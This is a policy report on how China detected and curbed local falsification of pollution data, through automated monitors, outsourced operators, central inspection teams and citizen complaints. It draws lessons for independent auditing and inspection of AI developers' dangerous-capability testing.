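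The air does not appear to have worsened at the same moment. Satellite measurements of aerosol optical depth, which is how much sunlight particles block on its way to the ground, did not jump, and neither did readings at US diplomatic missions in five Chinese cities.

A more serious worry is that cities could switch before their deadline, and some might have picked a clean month to disguise the jump. Among the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. But the deadlines fell on 1 January, in the season when Chinese air is dirtiest, so Greenstone and colleagues also paired stations that had switched with the nearest stations in cities that had not. Over the following year, the switched stations reported roughly 24% to 32% more PM10 than expected from the comparison.

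The results for other pollutants fit the same explanation. Officials seem to have falsified PM10 readings, which determined the official index more than 90% of the time, so a city gained little by hiding anything else. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

Of the 74 cities with unbroken records, 33 showed a statistically significant jump in reported pollution after automation, and in 12 the jump exceeded 75 micrograms per cubic metre. Poorer and dirtier cities hid more pollution. The share of a city's officials convicted of corruption did not clearly predict how much it hid, which suggests that pressure to meet targets mattered more than general corruption in the local administration.

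Online searches for anti-haze face masks tripled just after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. People had presumably been buying too little protection because their cities had understated the pollution. But the government was also publicising the dangers of pollution at the time, and Greenstone and colleagues could not separate the effect of that publicity from the effect of automation.

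In smaller cities, the monitors seem to have worked mainly by giving the central government a reliable way to judge local officials, without any newspaper or campaign group. Axbard and Deng studied 177 cities that received their first monitors in 2015 and found little sign that residents searched more for information about pollution. But local governments became 60% more likely to penalise factories within 10 km of a new monitor for air pollution, and each additional monitor cut a city's pollution by about 3%. The effect appeared only where the mayor still had a real chance of promotion.

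### Cotton in the samplers

Once the readings had left the instrument, a city could hardly touch them. It could still change the air that went in.

Li Sen ran the air-monitoring unit in Chang'an, a district of Xi'an in north-west China. In February and early March 2016, he and his colleagues tampered with monitoring equipment 28 times, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). They mostly stuffed the samplers with cotton padding, which filtered the air before the instrument measured it. Li testified that the director of the district's environmental bureau had told them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings".

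In Yanliang, another district of the city, the official in charge of the stations carried two samplers to a spot the security cameras did not cover and packed them with cotton balls. Two days later, the site recorded about 15 micrograms of PM2.5 while other sites in the district recorded more than four times as much. Ministry staff in Beijing noticed the abnormal levels remotely. Seven people went to prison for between 15 and 22 months.

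Comparing neighbouring stations worked well here, but only because officials had lowered some stations' readings so much. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that when the cotton pushed readings too low, officials in Xi'an sometimes took it out and put it back when pollution rose. An app showed them their district's index and ranking in real time, so they could see when they needed to cheat. If they had instead lowered the readings at every station in the district by 10%, no station would have stood out to Beijing.

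The Xi'an case is also evidence against the idea that hiring an outside contractor solves the problem. The ministry had already hired a company from Wuhan to maintain the Chang'an station and had forbidden unauthorised access, according to a case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. But when the station moved to the roof of a university building, Li kept a key and memorised the password to the monitors.

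Other cities sprayed a fine mist near their stations, which brings particles down as rain does. Fisman and colleagues reproduce a press photograph of a mist cannon firing into the air above a station.

Cities could also improve their scores legally by cleaning the air mainly near the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (*Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, 2024) used satellite data to compare areas close to automated monitors with areas farther away. Pollution near the monitors fell 3.2% relative to the rest. In a summary of the study, Yang and colleagues define "near" as within 3 km and report that the citywide effect was small and statistically insignificant.

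In 121 official documents, 72 cities set out special measures around the monitors, such as limits on coal use and traffic. Satellites detected 10.1% less industrial activity within 3 km of a monitor, and higher humidity, which is consistent with spraying water. The gap was wider in cities that had falsified data under the old system, so some of them seem to have switched from falsifying data to reducing pollution near the monitors. It was also wider in provinces where citizens took little part in environmental issues.

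This seems to contradict Axbard and Deng, who found that each additional monitor led to cleaner air across a whole city. Both studies may be right, because they looked at different places. Axbard and Deng compared small cities getting their first monitors, where any attention from Beijing was new. Yang and colleagues covered all three waves, including big cities with years of practice at managing their pollution numbers.

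### Six companies chosen in Beijing

The ministry knew about the tampering. In October 2015 it invited companies to bid to operate and maintain nearly all of its 1,497 stations in 367 cities. It lacked the staff to run so many stations itself, and private technicians were cheaper than civil servants. The winning companies took over during 2016.

The tender included several safeguards against local influence. The ministry divided the cities into 12 lots and gave six companies two lots each. Lots combined cities from distant provinces so no company would depend on one region. Lot 1, for example, covered all of Xinjiang in the far west along with some cities in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai. The ministry split most provinces between two operators, which made it possible to compare one company's readings with its neighbour's. Companies did not run stations in their home cities, and the ministry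 paid all the operating costs, so no operator needed money from the city it measured.

That last rule avoided a problem in the wider market for environmental testing, which the ministry had opened to private companies in February 2015. An official at the national monitoring centre had argued that protection departments should not be "both an athlete and a referee". But companies competed on price, and falsifying data became a cheap option, according to Caixin's *How A Corrupt Testing System Left Pollution Unchecked in China* (2019). In the tender for the national stations, the ministry scored bidders on experience, staffing and quality control as well as price.

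The handover appears to have helped. Axbard and Deng found that after the outside companies took over, station readings matched satellite data more closely and each monitor had a larger effect on enforcement and pollution. They treat the result as suggestive because the ministry switched all the cities at about the same time, leaving no clean comparison group.

### Doing business with the monitor

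The safeguards did not stop a city from buying monitors from the company that measured its air for the central government. The six operators also sold equipment and services to cities, which needed their own monitors for outlying districts and industrial zones in addition to the national stations.

Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus had signed with the six companies between 2015 and 2018. For each city, they compared purchases from its own operator with purchases from the other five. A city with a growing budget might buy more from all six, so only an extra rise for its own operator would be suspicious.

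After the reform, cities became much more likely to sign contracts with the companies that operated their monitors. Among pairs of cities and companies that did business at some point in the period, the chance of a contract in a given quarter was 12.5% before the reform. After it, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the city's own operator than for the other companies. The rise began in the first quarters after the reform and did not fade. Most cities never bought from most of the companies, so across all possible pairs the rise was 1.2 points from a base of 0.9%. In both cases, the chance more than doubled.

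The researchers then estimated how air quality changed after a city signed with its own operator. The table gives each estimate with an approximate 95% range.

| Measure | Change after the contract | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 reported by the stations | −5.6% | −9.1% to −2.1% |
| PM10 reported by the stations | −4.2% | −7.5% to −0.9% |
| Air quality index from the stations | −3.3% | −6.0% to −0.6% |
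| PM2.5 estimated from satellite data | +0.1% | −3.0% to +3.2% |

Before the contracts, the ground and satellite figures moved together. Immediately afterwards, the stations began to report cleaner air, but the satellite estimate did not change.

Rain normally lowers PM2.5 readings by washing particles out of the air. After a city signed with its operator, the link between rain and the readings also practically disappeared. Fisman and colleagues suggest that someone was spraying water near the stations on dry days, which would reduce the difference rain makes to the readings.

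Enforcement also shifted away from factories near the stations. The quarterly chance of an air-pollution penalty for factories within 15 km of a station fell by 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points relative to factories 30 to 45 km away, compared with a usual rate of 2.9%. In the estimate that separates the two groups, more than half of this gap came from extra penalties for the distant factories. The chance of a penalty near the stations fell by about 0.9 points, or roughly a third. The nearby factories were bigger and dirtier, with about twice the assets of the distant ones on average. A city government that could get a good reading from its operator had less reason to upset its largest employers with penalties.

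### Could the contracts be innocent?

Nobody has produced a document in which an operator promises low readings in exchange for business. Fisman and colleagues infer an unspoken bargain from the pattern, but other explanations are possible. Yang (2026), who led the study of pollution near monitors, raised several of them in a conference response with the same title as the paper, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*.

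One possible explanation is convenience, since a city that already deals with a company may find it easier, and perhaps cheaper, to hire the same one for its other stations. The best evidence against this is that the operator's extra business depended on the age of the city's party secretary, which convenience would not explain. City leaders have little chance of promotion after 57, because they must retire at 60 and need to be able to serve three years in a new post. Outside the four cities that report directly to Beijing, the extra business was about 22 percentage points greater where the secretary was 57 or younger at the time of the 2018 National People's Congress, when many promotions take place. Where the secretary was older, Fisman and colleagues found no clear effect.

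Yang also doubts whether the satellite data can serve as the benchmark for actual pollution. If a city moved its dirty workshops from 2 km to 8 km away from a station, the station would correctly report cleaner air, but a coarse satellite average would show no change. The concern is valid, because the main satellite data set comes in cells more than 50 km across, which the researchers interpolated to a finer grid. They also checked raw aerosol optical depth within 5 km of the stations, and it did not change after the contracts either. Yang accepts that this check helps but would like to see it done at more distances.

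If the cleaning around the monitors was real, there must also have been a reason for it to begin just when a city signed with its own operator. To check for one, the researchers compared those cities with others that had signed with one of the other five companies in the same month. In this comparison, the reported drop in PM2.5 grew to about 8%, so a general burst of spending on monitoring does not explain it.

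Yang points out that the local contracts were not worth much, while a company caught cheating could lose its national contract. But if the national work brought an operator 20 million yuan in profit and one city's contract brought 1 million, cheating would still pay if the company put the chance of being caught below 5%. The weather moves the readings by far more than 5% every day, so a station that reads 5% too low is hard to spot, and an operator might well have taken the risk.

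In the city of Linfen, some of the operator's staff apparently took part in tampering. *City told to correct problems of false air data* (Hou, 2018) reported that people had tampered with six stations there more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, after the outsourcing reform. According to China Daily, the head of the environmental bureau had asked an official for ways to "beautify" the data. Yang says that the tampering cut the readings by 30% to 50%, and that the 16 people detained included staff of the hired operator, one of the six companies. The company lost its qualification, paid fines and was put on an industry blacklist. Yang does not mention a side contract in Linfen, so the case shows that an operator's staff could be drawn in, but not how.

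Fisman and colleagues acknowledge that cities were not assigned their contracts at random. A city might reward an operator that had already reported low readings, or an operator might keep its readings high until the city gave it work. The researchers saw neither pattern in the months before the contracts, and they think a private company would hardly dare to blackmail a Chinese city government. They also did not know exactly when each station changed hands in 2016. When they excluded that year, the fall in PM2.5 became larger, but the fall in PM10 was no longer statistically significant.

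They calculate that the side deals undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that made them, but this figure needs care. In the more polluted half of China's cities, satellite-measured PM2.5 improved by 0.56 micrograms less where the city had signed with its operator. The researchers had no direct estimate of what the outsourcing reform achieved, so they divided that 0.56 by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, Axbard and Deng's later estimate of what real-time monitoring had achieved. They found no clear difference in the cleaner half, and only 34 of the 291 cities they compared had signed such a contract. A small group of dirty cities may therefore have lost most or all of the benefit.

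Yang is more optimistic, concluding that the reform made cheating more expensive, because local bureaus that could once tamper for free now had to give operators contracts in return for their cooperation. The size of the effects supports this. Automation exposed a PM10 gap of around 35%, while the later deals seem to have brought back a distortion of about 4% in a minority of cities. Monitoring in China improved a great deal over these years, even though a few cities found a new way to distort the readings.

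### Hiring auditors for AI models

The CAC could copy the ministry's design by hiring laboratories to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities before release, assigning each laboratory to developers outside its own province, and paying the fees itself. This would be much better than relying on vendors who are paid only if a filing succeeds.

The pollution case shows why it is not enough for the regulator to pay the auditor's fee. An auditor that earned 2 million yuan from the CAC for testing a developer's model and 10 million from the same developer for security work would have reason to please the developer, even without a bribe. The district government might also want its best-known firm to pass, and it could hire the auditor to build a data platform for local hospitals without anyone mentioning the test. In Xi'an and Linfen the pressure came from officials, so a rule that covered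 only the developer's money would miss much of the danger.

The obvious remedy is to bar auditors from other business with the companies they test, and with those companies' local governments, for some years before and after. Fisman and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for the monitoring stations, but warn that it could discourage companies from bidding. This problem would be worse with AI, because few laboratories can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and those few have plenty of other customers. A regulator might have to pay them enough that they could rely on audits for all their income.

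Disclosure would be cheaper and might catch a lot. The researchers found the pattern in the operators' contracts because the finance ministry kept a public database of government purchases. Since 2024 the public has been able to see only the most recent three years of records, so outsiders would now struggle to repeat the study. Contracts between an AI auditor and a private developer would not appear in such a database unless the regulator required both sides to publish them.

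The satellite matters as much as the contracts, because without it the falling readings would have looked like success. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a second test, with questions the first auditor has never seen, run by people whom neither the developer nor its local government can influence. Testers abroad can do this for any model they can download, and a central laboratory with a right of access could do it for the rest.

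A second test has two limits that the satellite did not have. It cannot show whether the developer ran its own test before release, so proof of that would have to come from records inside the company or, in part, from sensors on AI chips. Also, no country releases enough advanced models in a year for statistics to reveal an auditor who is slightly too lenient. Fisman and colleagues needed almost 1.5 million daily readings to detect a distortion of 5.6%. The regulator would have to retest individual models thoroughly and choose them without telling the auditor in advance.

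## Inspection teams sent from Beijing to the provinces

Automatic monitors gave Beijing better information about a city's air, but they could not make the city's leaders act on it. The local environmental bureau was badly placed to do so because it answered to those leaders. In December 2015 the central government began sending inspectors to the provinces to examine officials as well as factories. By the end of 2017 the teams had covered all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China, and Xinhua reported in August 2026 that they had completed three full rounds.

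### Who comes, and what they can do

Under the 2019 inspection rules, which new regulations replaced in 2025, a serving or recently retired official of provincial or ministerial rank led each team, with a serving leader of the environment ministry as deputy. Most other members came from the ministry's regional inspection offices, and none could inspect an area where they had local ties. Ministerial-level officials still usually lead the teams, according to China Daily.

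Rank matters because a Chinese official can rarely compel someone more senior to act. A city's pollution inspector is several grades below the city's party secretary, whereas a minister has the same rank as a provincial governor and outranks the province's mayors. The teams work for a leading group under the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the Party's highest bodies, according to Xinhua's account of the 2025 regulations. Gao and Huang (2022), two Xinhua reporters, wrote that Xi Jinping personally reviews every inspection report and every plan for fixing the problems found.

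A regular visit lasts about a month. The 2019 rules let a team interview leaders one by one, copy files, sit in on meetings and gather evidence in the province's cities. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) reports that teams in the first round gave provinces at most six weeks' notice and visited firms unannounced.

Residents can report polluters by telephone or post. Xinhua reported that seven teams received 34,896 complaints during their visits in May and June 2026 and accepted 27,504 as valid. After merging duplicates, they passed 20,154 to the governments under inspection, which had settled or partly settled 12,059 by the time the teams left. Passing complaints to these governments is the weak point, because they may have been protecting the polluters. The teams oversee the follow-up and revisit some cases, and the 2019 rules made retaliation against informants punishable.

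The teams leave punishment to other bodies. They hand case files to the Party's discipline commission, to the department that manages officials' careers, or sometimes to the inspected government, and they refer suspected crimes to the police or prosecutors. Karplus and Wu report that in the first round the authorities punished over 29,000 companies, detained 1,527 people and held almost 18,000 officials accountable, which can mean anything from a warning to dismissal. The fines came to 1.4 billion yuan, an average of about 48,000 yuan per company, which is a very small sum for a big power company.

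The authorities have also published 349 cases over the three rounds, and the 2019 rules required them to publish the main findings and the corrections. The public learns much less from the CAC's filing notices. But the teams are not independent watchdogs, since their current discipline rules forbid members from expressing personal views publicly. They can embarrass a province only with Beijing's consent, and a foreign government cannot know what they left out.

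### One month of cleaner air

Karplus and Wu studied how the first round of inspections affected sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-fired power plants. A plant can remove nearly all of the gas with a scrubber, a device on the exhaust stack, but by one estimate, running it costs a quarter of the operator's profit margin. About 80% of the plants already had a scrubber. The gas is invisible, so a regulator at the gate cannot easily tell whether the scrubber is on.

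The study covered 973 plants in 89 cities and used readings from the public monitor nearest each plant. The teams reached different provinces at different times, for reasons that had little to do with pollution, so plants still waiting for a visit could serve as the comparison group. If, for example, sulphur dioxide fell from 40 to 28 micrograms near inspected plants and from 40 to 38 near the others, the estimated effect of inspection would be a drop of 10 micrograms. Karplus and Wu also reweighted the comparison plants to match the inspected ones on ownership, age, local income and earlier pollution.

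While the teams were present, sulphur dioxide near the plants fell by 25% to 27%. Nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with the amount of coal burned, fell by only 3% to 7% at plants without equipment to remove them, so most of the drop in sulphur dioxide must have come from switching on scrubbers. For nearly six months afterwards, the plants produced 3% to 6% more than usual, apparently to make up for lost output.

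By 24 to 36 weeks after the visit, the reduction in sulphur dioxide had disappeared. In the version of the study published in 2023, the initial fall has a wider range, 25% to 52%, and pollution reverted by 54% to 62% on average, so the relapse may not have been complete. Even so, a short-lived cut does little to lower average pollution over several years. A 25% cut that lasted a month and then faded steadily to nothing over the next six would average just under 3% over three years.

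During the visit, state-owned plants that answered to provincial or national authorities cleaned up as well as those under the city government, but they relapsed sooner. Once the team had left, a city bureau had to enforce the rules against companies that outranked it.

Beijing could have seen the relapse, because the monitors sent it hourly readings. Karplus and Wu offer three possible reasons why the central government launched inspections whose effect did not last. It may have been serious about local lapses but unwilling to infringe on local authority by punishing firms directly, and so accepted a temporary crackdown instead. It may have wanted information about local problems and discontent. Or it may have wanted to show effort and put the blame on local officials. Karplus and Wu cannot tell from their data which reason is right.

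### Did other researchers find the same?

Other researchers also found quick improvements, but they disagree about which pollutants fell. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* (2019) found reductions in PM10, PM2.5 and carbon monoxide, but none in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide or ozone. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (2023), which used daily data from 285 cities, found that the gains lasted for PM10 and sulphur dioxide but not for PM2.5 or the overall index.

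Both studies looked for a jump in city readings around the date of the visit. City averages mix emissions from power plants, traffic and household heating, so the plant study deserves more weight on sulphur dioxide. All three studies depend largely on official monitors, and a city willing to spray water near a station had most reason to do it while inspectors were in town. However, spraying would not remove carbon monoxide, so at least the fall in carbon monoxide was probably real.

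The threat of inspection also affected cities that the teams did not visit. Zhou, Feng and Chen (2021), in *Deterrent Effect of Central Environmental Supervision System*, found that PM2.5 fell by 5.92% in uninspected cities next to inspected ones in the same province, but did not change significantly in neighbouring cities across the provincial border. Cleaner air from the inspected cities could have blown across the border too, so the more likely cause is that the neighbours in the same province shared the provincial leaders whom the team was examining.

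Zhang, Chen and Guo (2018), in *Does central supervision enhance local environmental enforcement?*, studied a different arrangement, a programme that put selected polluters under central supervision. They compared firms on either side of the cut-off for selection and found that supervision significantly reduced discharges of organic water pollution. This suggests that Beijing can change a firm's behaviour by keeping it under supervision, though it does not show that visiting teams work.

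### Closures, rehearsals and scapegoats

An official who fears an inspection team may close every workshop in town. Suppose there are 100 workshops and 20 of them break the rules. Finding the 20 takes weeks of skilled work, but closing all 100 until the team leaves takes one order, and the owners bear the cost. The 80 owners who obeyed the rules then learn that doing so did not protect them.

The 2019 rules made such blanket shutdowns punishable, so local governments had presumably been using them. Seven years later, the teams were still declaring their opposition to the practice. The official documents contain no totals, so it is hard to say how much damage the closures did or whether the ban has reduced them.

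Local governments also prepare for inspections. Zhuang, Hu and You (2019), in *环保督察与地方环保部门的组织调适和扩权*, followed one county that set up a leading group and gave its environment bureau a temporary unit to handle the visit. The preparations were not all for show, since the bureau, previously a weak department, gained authority over others and kept some of it afterwards. After the visits that ended in November 2026, the environment ministry reported that its teams had verified cases elsewhere of officials making only token efforts and faking results.

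The authorities can also punish officials for show. In the same statement, the ministry opposes indiscriminate blame and punishing people instead of fixing the problem. The first round shows the risk, since the authorities held almost 18,000 officials accountable and the power plants still went back to polluting. Some of those officials may have had no control over the plants.

### Coming back, with careers at stake

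Defenders of the system can reply that the first round was a poor test, because the government announced only after it ended that the inspections would be repeated every few years. Until then, a plant manager could reasonably treat the visit as a one-time event. Someone who expects another team, and knows that the last report will affect the next promotion, has more reason to keep the scrubber running.

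In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, Wu found that return visits about two years after the first ones had a weaker effect, because plants had learned how serious the campaign was. The improvement may have lasted longer where the central government focused directly on the firms that outranked the city.

Residents also complained less about air pollution when inspectors returned to cities where it had gone back to its old level after the first visit. A second team may therefore hear less from the places where the first one failed. Wu also found that complainants, who reported polluters ranging from barbecue stalls to aluminium smelters, could not identify the worst ones.

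Beijing has since moved towards inspecting powerful firms directly. The second round included two centrally owned companies, and the first inspections under the 2025 regulations covered three, according to Xinhua's *China launches first environmental inspections under new regulations* (2025). *Curbing elite capture or enhancing resources*, a study of reforms that moved environmental enforcement up from local governments, supports this approach. It found that the reforms reduced pollution by curbing local protectionism, not by giving inspectors more resources.

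Career penalties have become heavier too. Measures that the Party and government issued in August 2026 make leaders liable for life for serious environmental damage, even after they move or retire. Sham corrections and orders to falsify monitoring data are grounds for punishment, and officials under investigation cannot be promoted until their cases are decided. The measures are too new for anyone to have studied their effect.

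A case from June 2026 illustrates the problem these teams face. Xinhua's *Sacrificing environment for economic growth, official draws scrutiny* (2026) reported the discipline commission's allegations that Wang Chengbing, a former Party chief of Jinxi County in Jiangxi, had brought in heavily polluting chemical firms and pressed the environmental authorities to be lenient with them, despite repeated complaints from residents. By the time the commission named him, he had served as deputy head of a provincial department.

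Repeated inspections have not removed the basic problem. In September 2026, Xinhua reported that third-round teams had found some provinces still rushing into energy-hungry, high-emission projects. The inspected governments had 45 working days to draw up correction plans. Combining the visits with continuous data would probably help. J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China* describes a trial with 297 firms in which researchers give inspectors hourly emissions data to see whether it changes which firms get inspected.

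### Sending a team to an AI developer

An AI version of these teams would visit developers and check whether they had really run their dangerous-capability tests. It would need people who could tell a serious test from a token one. Such people are scarce, and many work for the companies it would inspect.

The team would also need access to the company's systems. Copied documents may be false, so inspectors would have to see the original test logs, question the engineers and run their own tests on the unreleased model. Their job would be easier than that of the pollution teams in one respect, because a factory can turn its scrubber back on before inspectors arrive, but a test skipped before release would still be missing from the record two years later.

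A company with six weeks' notice of an inspection could run a test late and backdate the results. To prevent this, the regulator could require developers to submit a digital fingerprint of their results file on the day of each test. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code. It would prove that the file existed by that day, but not that its contents were true. Inspectors would also have to visit before release, because nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

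Beijing could easily give a team enough rank to overrule a city that wanted its best-known firm to pass. Overruling a protector in the central government would be harder. The power plants that answered to superiors above the city were the quickest to relapse, and the central government is now seeking stakes in AI start-ups. A team would have to report to someone with more authority than the company's protectors, including any in the ministries.

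China does not appear to have a body that combines high rank with the power to demand AI models and the ability to test them. The Cyberspace Administration of China has power over releases but relies heavily on company paperwork, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models but has no known right to demand them. The environmental inspection teams sent from Beijing have the necessary rank but do not inspect AI developers. AI inspections could at least be more frequent than regular environmental ones, which are years apart in any one province. Three teams making month-long visits all year could inspect each of ten leading developers three or four times.

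The first environmental inspection team set out about five months after the leadership approved the idea in July 2015. The leadership could probably authorize AI inspections just as quickly, but training people to evaluate models would take longer.

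## An experiment with citizens' complaints about polluters

Residents can complain about polluters all year, while inspection teams from Beijing leave after a month. Since 2013 the central government has required provinces and cities to publish hourly emissions readings for the largest factories, which residents can cite in their complaints. In 2020 researchers from American and Chinese universities tested whether such complaints make local regulators act.

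### Readings anyone could check

By January 2020, sensors on smokestacks and waste pipes tracked 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75% of China's industrial air and water pollution. Official websites show each reading beside the plant's legal limit (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024, *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*). Contractors designated by the environment ministry install the sensors, and cameras watch them around the clock, so the readings are harder to falsify than those from the early air-quality monitors.

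Publishing the readings did not stop the violations. More than a third of the plants broke a limit in 2019, even though the local environmental bureaus could see the published data. A bureau has to confirm a violation on site, warn the plant, wait a month and inspect again before it can impose a large fine or a shutdown. The ministry has also told officials that on-site readings outweigh automatic ones, according to Dialogue Earth's *People power*. Almost all the large plants the researchers visited already had the equipment to comply, but some switched it off at times to save energy.

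### Nearly 3,000 complaints

The researchers first assigned every plant at random to one of three groups. They did nothing about one-seventh of the plants. For five-sevenths, a volunteer complained privately about each violation by messaging the city's environmental bureau, using the ministry's complaints website, calling its hotline or phoning the company. For the last seventh, a volunteer posted each complaint on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau, so anyone could read the complaint and any reply.

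From 6 May to 31 December 2020, an algorithm picked out the plants that had exceeded a limit the day before. Twelve graduate students then checked the alarms without knowing which group each plant was in. Readings can also jump when a plant shuts down or a sensor fails. The students accepted only 5,366 of the 12,596 alarms, so posting the raw data would have meant accusing many innocent companies.

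The volunteers, recruited through three Chinese environmental groups, filed 2,941 complaints without mentioning any organisation. Public and private complaints had much the same wording. They named the plant, the pollutant and the date, and asked for a check.

### What changed at the plants

The table shows the average results for each group. Chemical oxygen demand is a standard measure of organic pollution in water.

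| Group | Chance of a violation on a given day | Violation days per plant per year at that rate | Sulphur dioxide concentration | Chemical oxygen demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complaints | 0.94% | 3.4 | – | – |
| Private complaints | 0.71% (24% lower) | 2.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Public complaints | 0.36% (62% lower) | 1.3 | 12.2% lower | 3.7% lower |

The statistical evidence is stronger for the fall in sulphur dioxide than for the fall in water pollution. Plants did not release more gas or water to compensate, so their total emissions fell too.

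These averages include the many plants that never broke a limit and so never drew a complaint. In the public group, only about 10% of the daily observations came from plants that had already received a complaint. Buntaine and colleagues estimate that the chance of a violation on a given day fell by about 6 percentage points among those plants.

Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the weeks before the experiment. Readings of more than twice the limit became rarer, and many plants' readings fell below 40% of the limit, which is what would happen if they had switched idle equipment back on. State-owned plants responded at least as strongly as private ones, which is encouraging because the state-owned power plants above city level had relapsed fastest after the inspection teams left.

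The effect grew over the first months and then held steady. But the volunteers kept complaining until the end, so the experiment did not test whether the plants would return to their earlier behavior once the complaints stopped.

### Did pollution move to other plants?

A bureau with few inspectors might respond to complaints by neglecting other plants. Those plants would then pollute more, and comparing them with plants that drew complaints would exaggerate the benefit. To check for this, the researchers varied the share of plants open to complaints. They assigned 95% of plants to the complaint groups in 60% of cities, and 70% of plants in the rest.

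Plants in the no-complaint group did not break the rules significantly more often in the cities with more complaints. Only one plant in twenty there belonged to that group, so the estimate is rough. Air-quality stations, which the plants do not control, measured about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in the cities with more complaints. This result is significant only at the 10% level, but it is still good evidence that complaints did not merely move pollution around.

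### Why a public post worked better

The bureaus learned from a complaint that somebody minded the pollution and, when the complaint was public, that other people could see it. They learned nothing new about the pollution itself, because they already had the readings.

To test whether visibility mattered, the researchers paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the public posts. The other posts got fewer than one on average. The extra likes and shares raised the chance of a reply by about 6 percentage points, from 15.5%, and made replies twice as long. The chance that a bureau documented an on-site inspection rose by nearly 65%. There were only about 400 public posts, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

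Buntaine and colleagues attribute the results to local officials' fear of unrest. Staff at bureaus in Hebei and Jiangsu provinces told them that local politicians gave unofficial orders not to harm production and jobs, but that a protest could end a career. A regulator under both pressures goes easy on an important factory until people get angry in public. Consistent with this, public complaints cut violations most where the head of the bureau was in the last three years of a five-year term and might soon be promoted. Before the experiment, plants in those places had broken the rules more often.

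Several other explanations fit the evidence less well:

- Makers of consumer goods, which have a public image to protect, did not respond more than other companies.
- The posts did not prompt other citizens to complain.
- Complaining to both the bureau and the company in private added little, so a public post did not work just by reaching both.
- Threats to inform higher officials or the media, added at random to some complaints, made no clear difference.

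Even so, ten likes fall far short of a protest. The bureaus may have been very cautious, or they may have been reacting partly to ordinary embarrassment. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Bureaus formally answered about 59% of private complaints and 15.5% of unpromoted public posts, though the two rates are not strictly comparable. The public posts still reduced violations more, so a government that judged the two methods by response rate would have chosen the less effective one.

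Each complaint took a volunteer less than five minutes. The researchers estimate that posting about every violation in China would cost around 170,000 yuan a year in volunteers' time and prevent pollution valued at 360 million yuan or more, using the official pollution charges. They leave out the companies' costs and assume that officials would take the 50,000th post as seriously as the first few hundred.

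### The environmental groups Beijing tolerates

Volunteers were already filing complaints like these before the experiment. Green Jiangnan, a group in Suzhou, checks the published readings daily and reports violations. Hebei's environment department once gave it a 500-yuan prize, according to Dialogue Earth.

The best-known group is the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE) in Beijing. Ma Jun, who had reported for the *South China Morning Post* and published the book *China's Water Crisis* in 1999, founded it in 2006. IPE put government pollution records on an online map. At first there was little to show. In 2011 an environmental bureau in Shandong asked for a talk, according to GovInsider's *How pollution data pressured China to clean up its act*. Ma recalls being "a bit nervous", but the head of the bureau wanted help.

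After the government began publishing hourly readings of fine particles in 2013, IPE and its partners pressed it to name the sources too. When factory data became available, IPE added them to its Blue Map app, which had 3.8 million users by 2023, according to The China Project's *A rare environmental success story* (2023). The South China Morning Post reported that companies with poor readings could lose contracts with multinationals such as Apple, a threat that Ma found worked better than government fines.

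IPE also rates cities on whether they publish what the law requires, such as factories' violations and the outcome of complaints. A city that does exactly what the rules demand scores 60 out of 100 and can earn extra points by making the information easy to find and use. Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, tested the ratings with IPE in 50 cities that nobody had rated before. They scored all 50 but published the scores of only 25, chosen at random. The other 25 did not know they were being scored.

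Both groups began at about 40 points. After a year the published cities had reached 48.8 and the others 41.5, so the published cities had improved by 7.3 points more. After two years they stood at 53.4 and 46.3. The second-year difference is less certain statistically, and even the published cities fell short of the legal minimum.

The ratings seem to have worked differently from the Weibo posts. Anderson and colleagues found little sign that residents or the press paid more attention to pollution in the rated cities. They think the ratings mainly made it easier for higher officials to check on cities, which leads to fewer breaches in their model. Suppose a city's breach does the central government 100 units of harm through public discontent, and catching it undoes 80. If a check takes effort equal to 20 units, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of a breach is above 20/80, or 25%.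 Below that, the central government stops checking and cities start to cheat, so the breach rate settles at 25%. If an NGO halves the effort of a check, the rate falls to 12.5%.

Heavier penalties do not reduce cheating in this model, because the central government responds by checking less often. The deterrence example at the start of this report instead held the chance of detection fixed.

The researchers needed about one person-week to score a city. At that rate, scoring all 338 of China's prefectural cities would take six or seven person-years, which a ministry could easily staff. IPE's independence from the local bureaus was therefore probably more valuable than the labour IPE saved.

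*Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) followed the same cities until 2020. Cities with published ratings had 9.6% less fine-particle pollution and 90% more environmental inspections than cities with unpublished ratings, and their plants broke pollution limits on 37% fewer days. Satellite data supported the improvement in air quality. These effects are large for a seven-point rise in openness, and each group had only 25 cities, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

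### Complaints on forbidden subjects

Both experiments depended on the approval of the central government, which had set the limits, ordered the publication of the data and told cities to open channels for complaints. The researchers were in daily contact with the volunteers and heard of no reprisals. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) claimed in an earlier summary, *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution*, that the method works "at least in certain domains".

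Environmental groups keep their freedom partly by staying within these limits. Anderson and colleagues write that national rules make it illegal for groups to openly press officials to change policy, and that groups gain influence mainly by cooperating with the government. The researchers expected little censorship of posts about pollution because the central government approves the topic.

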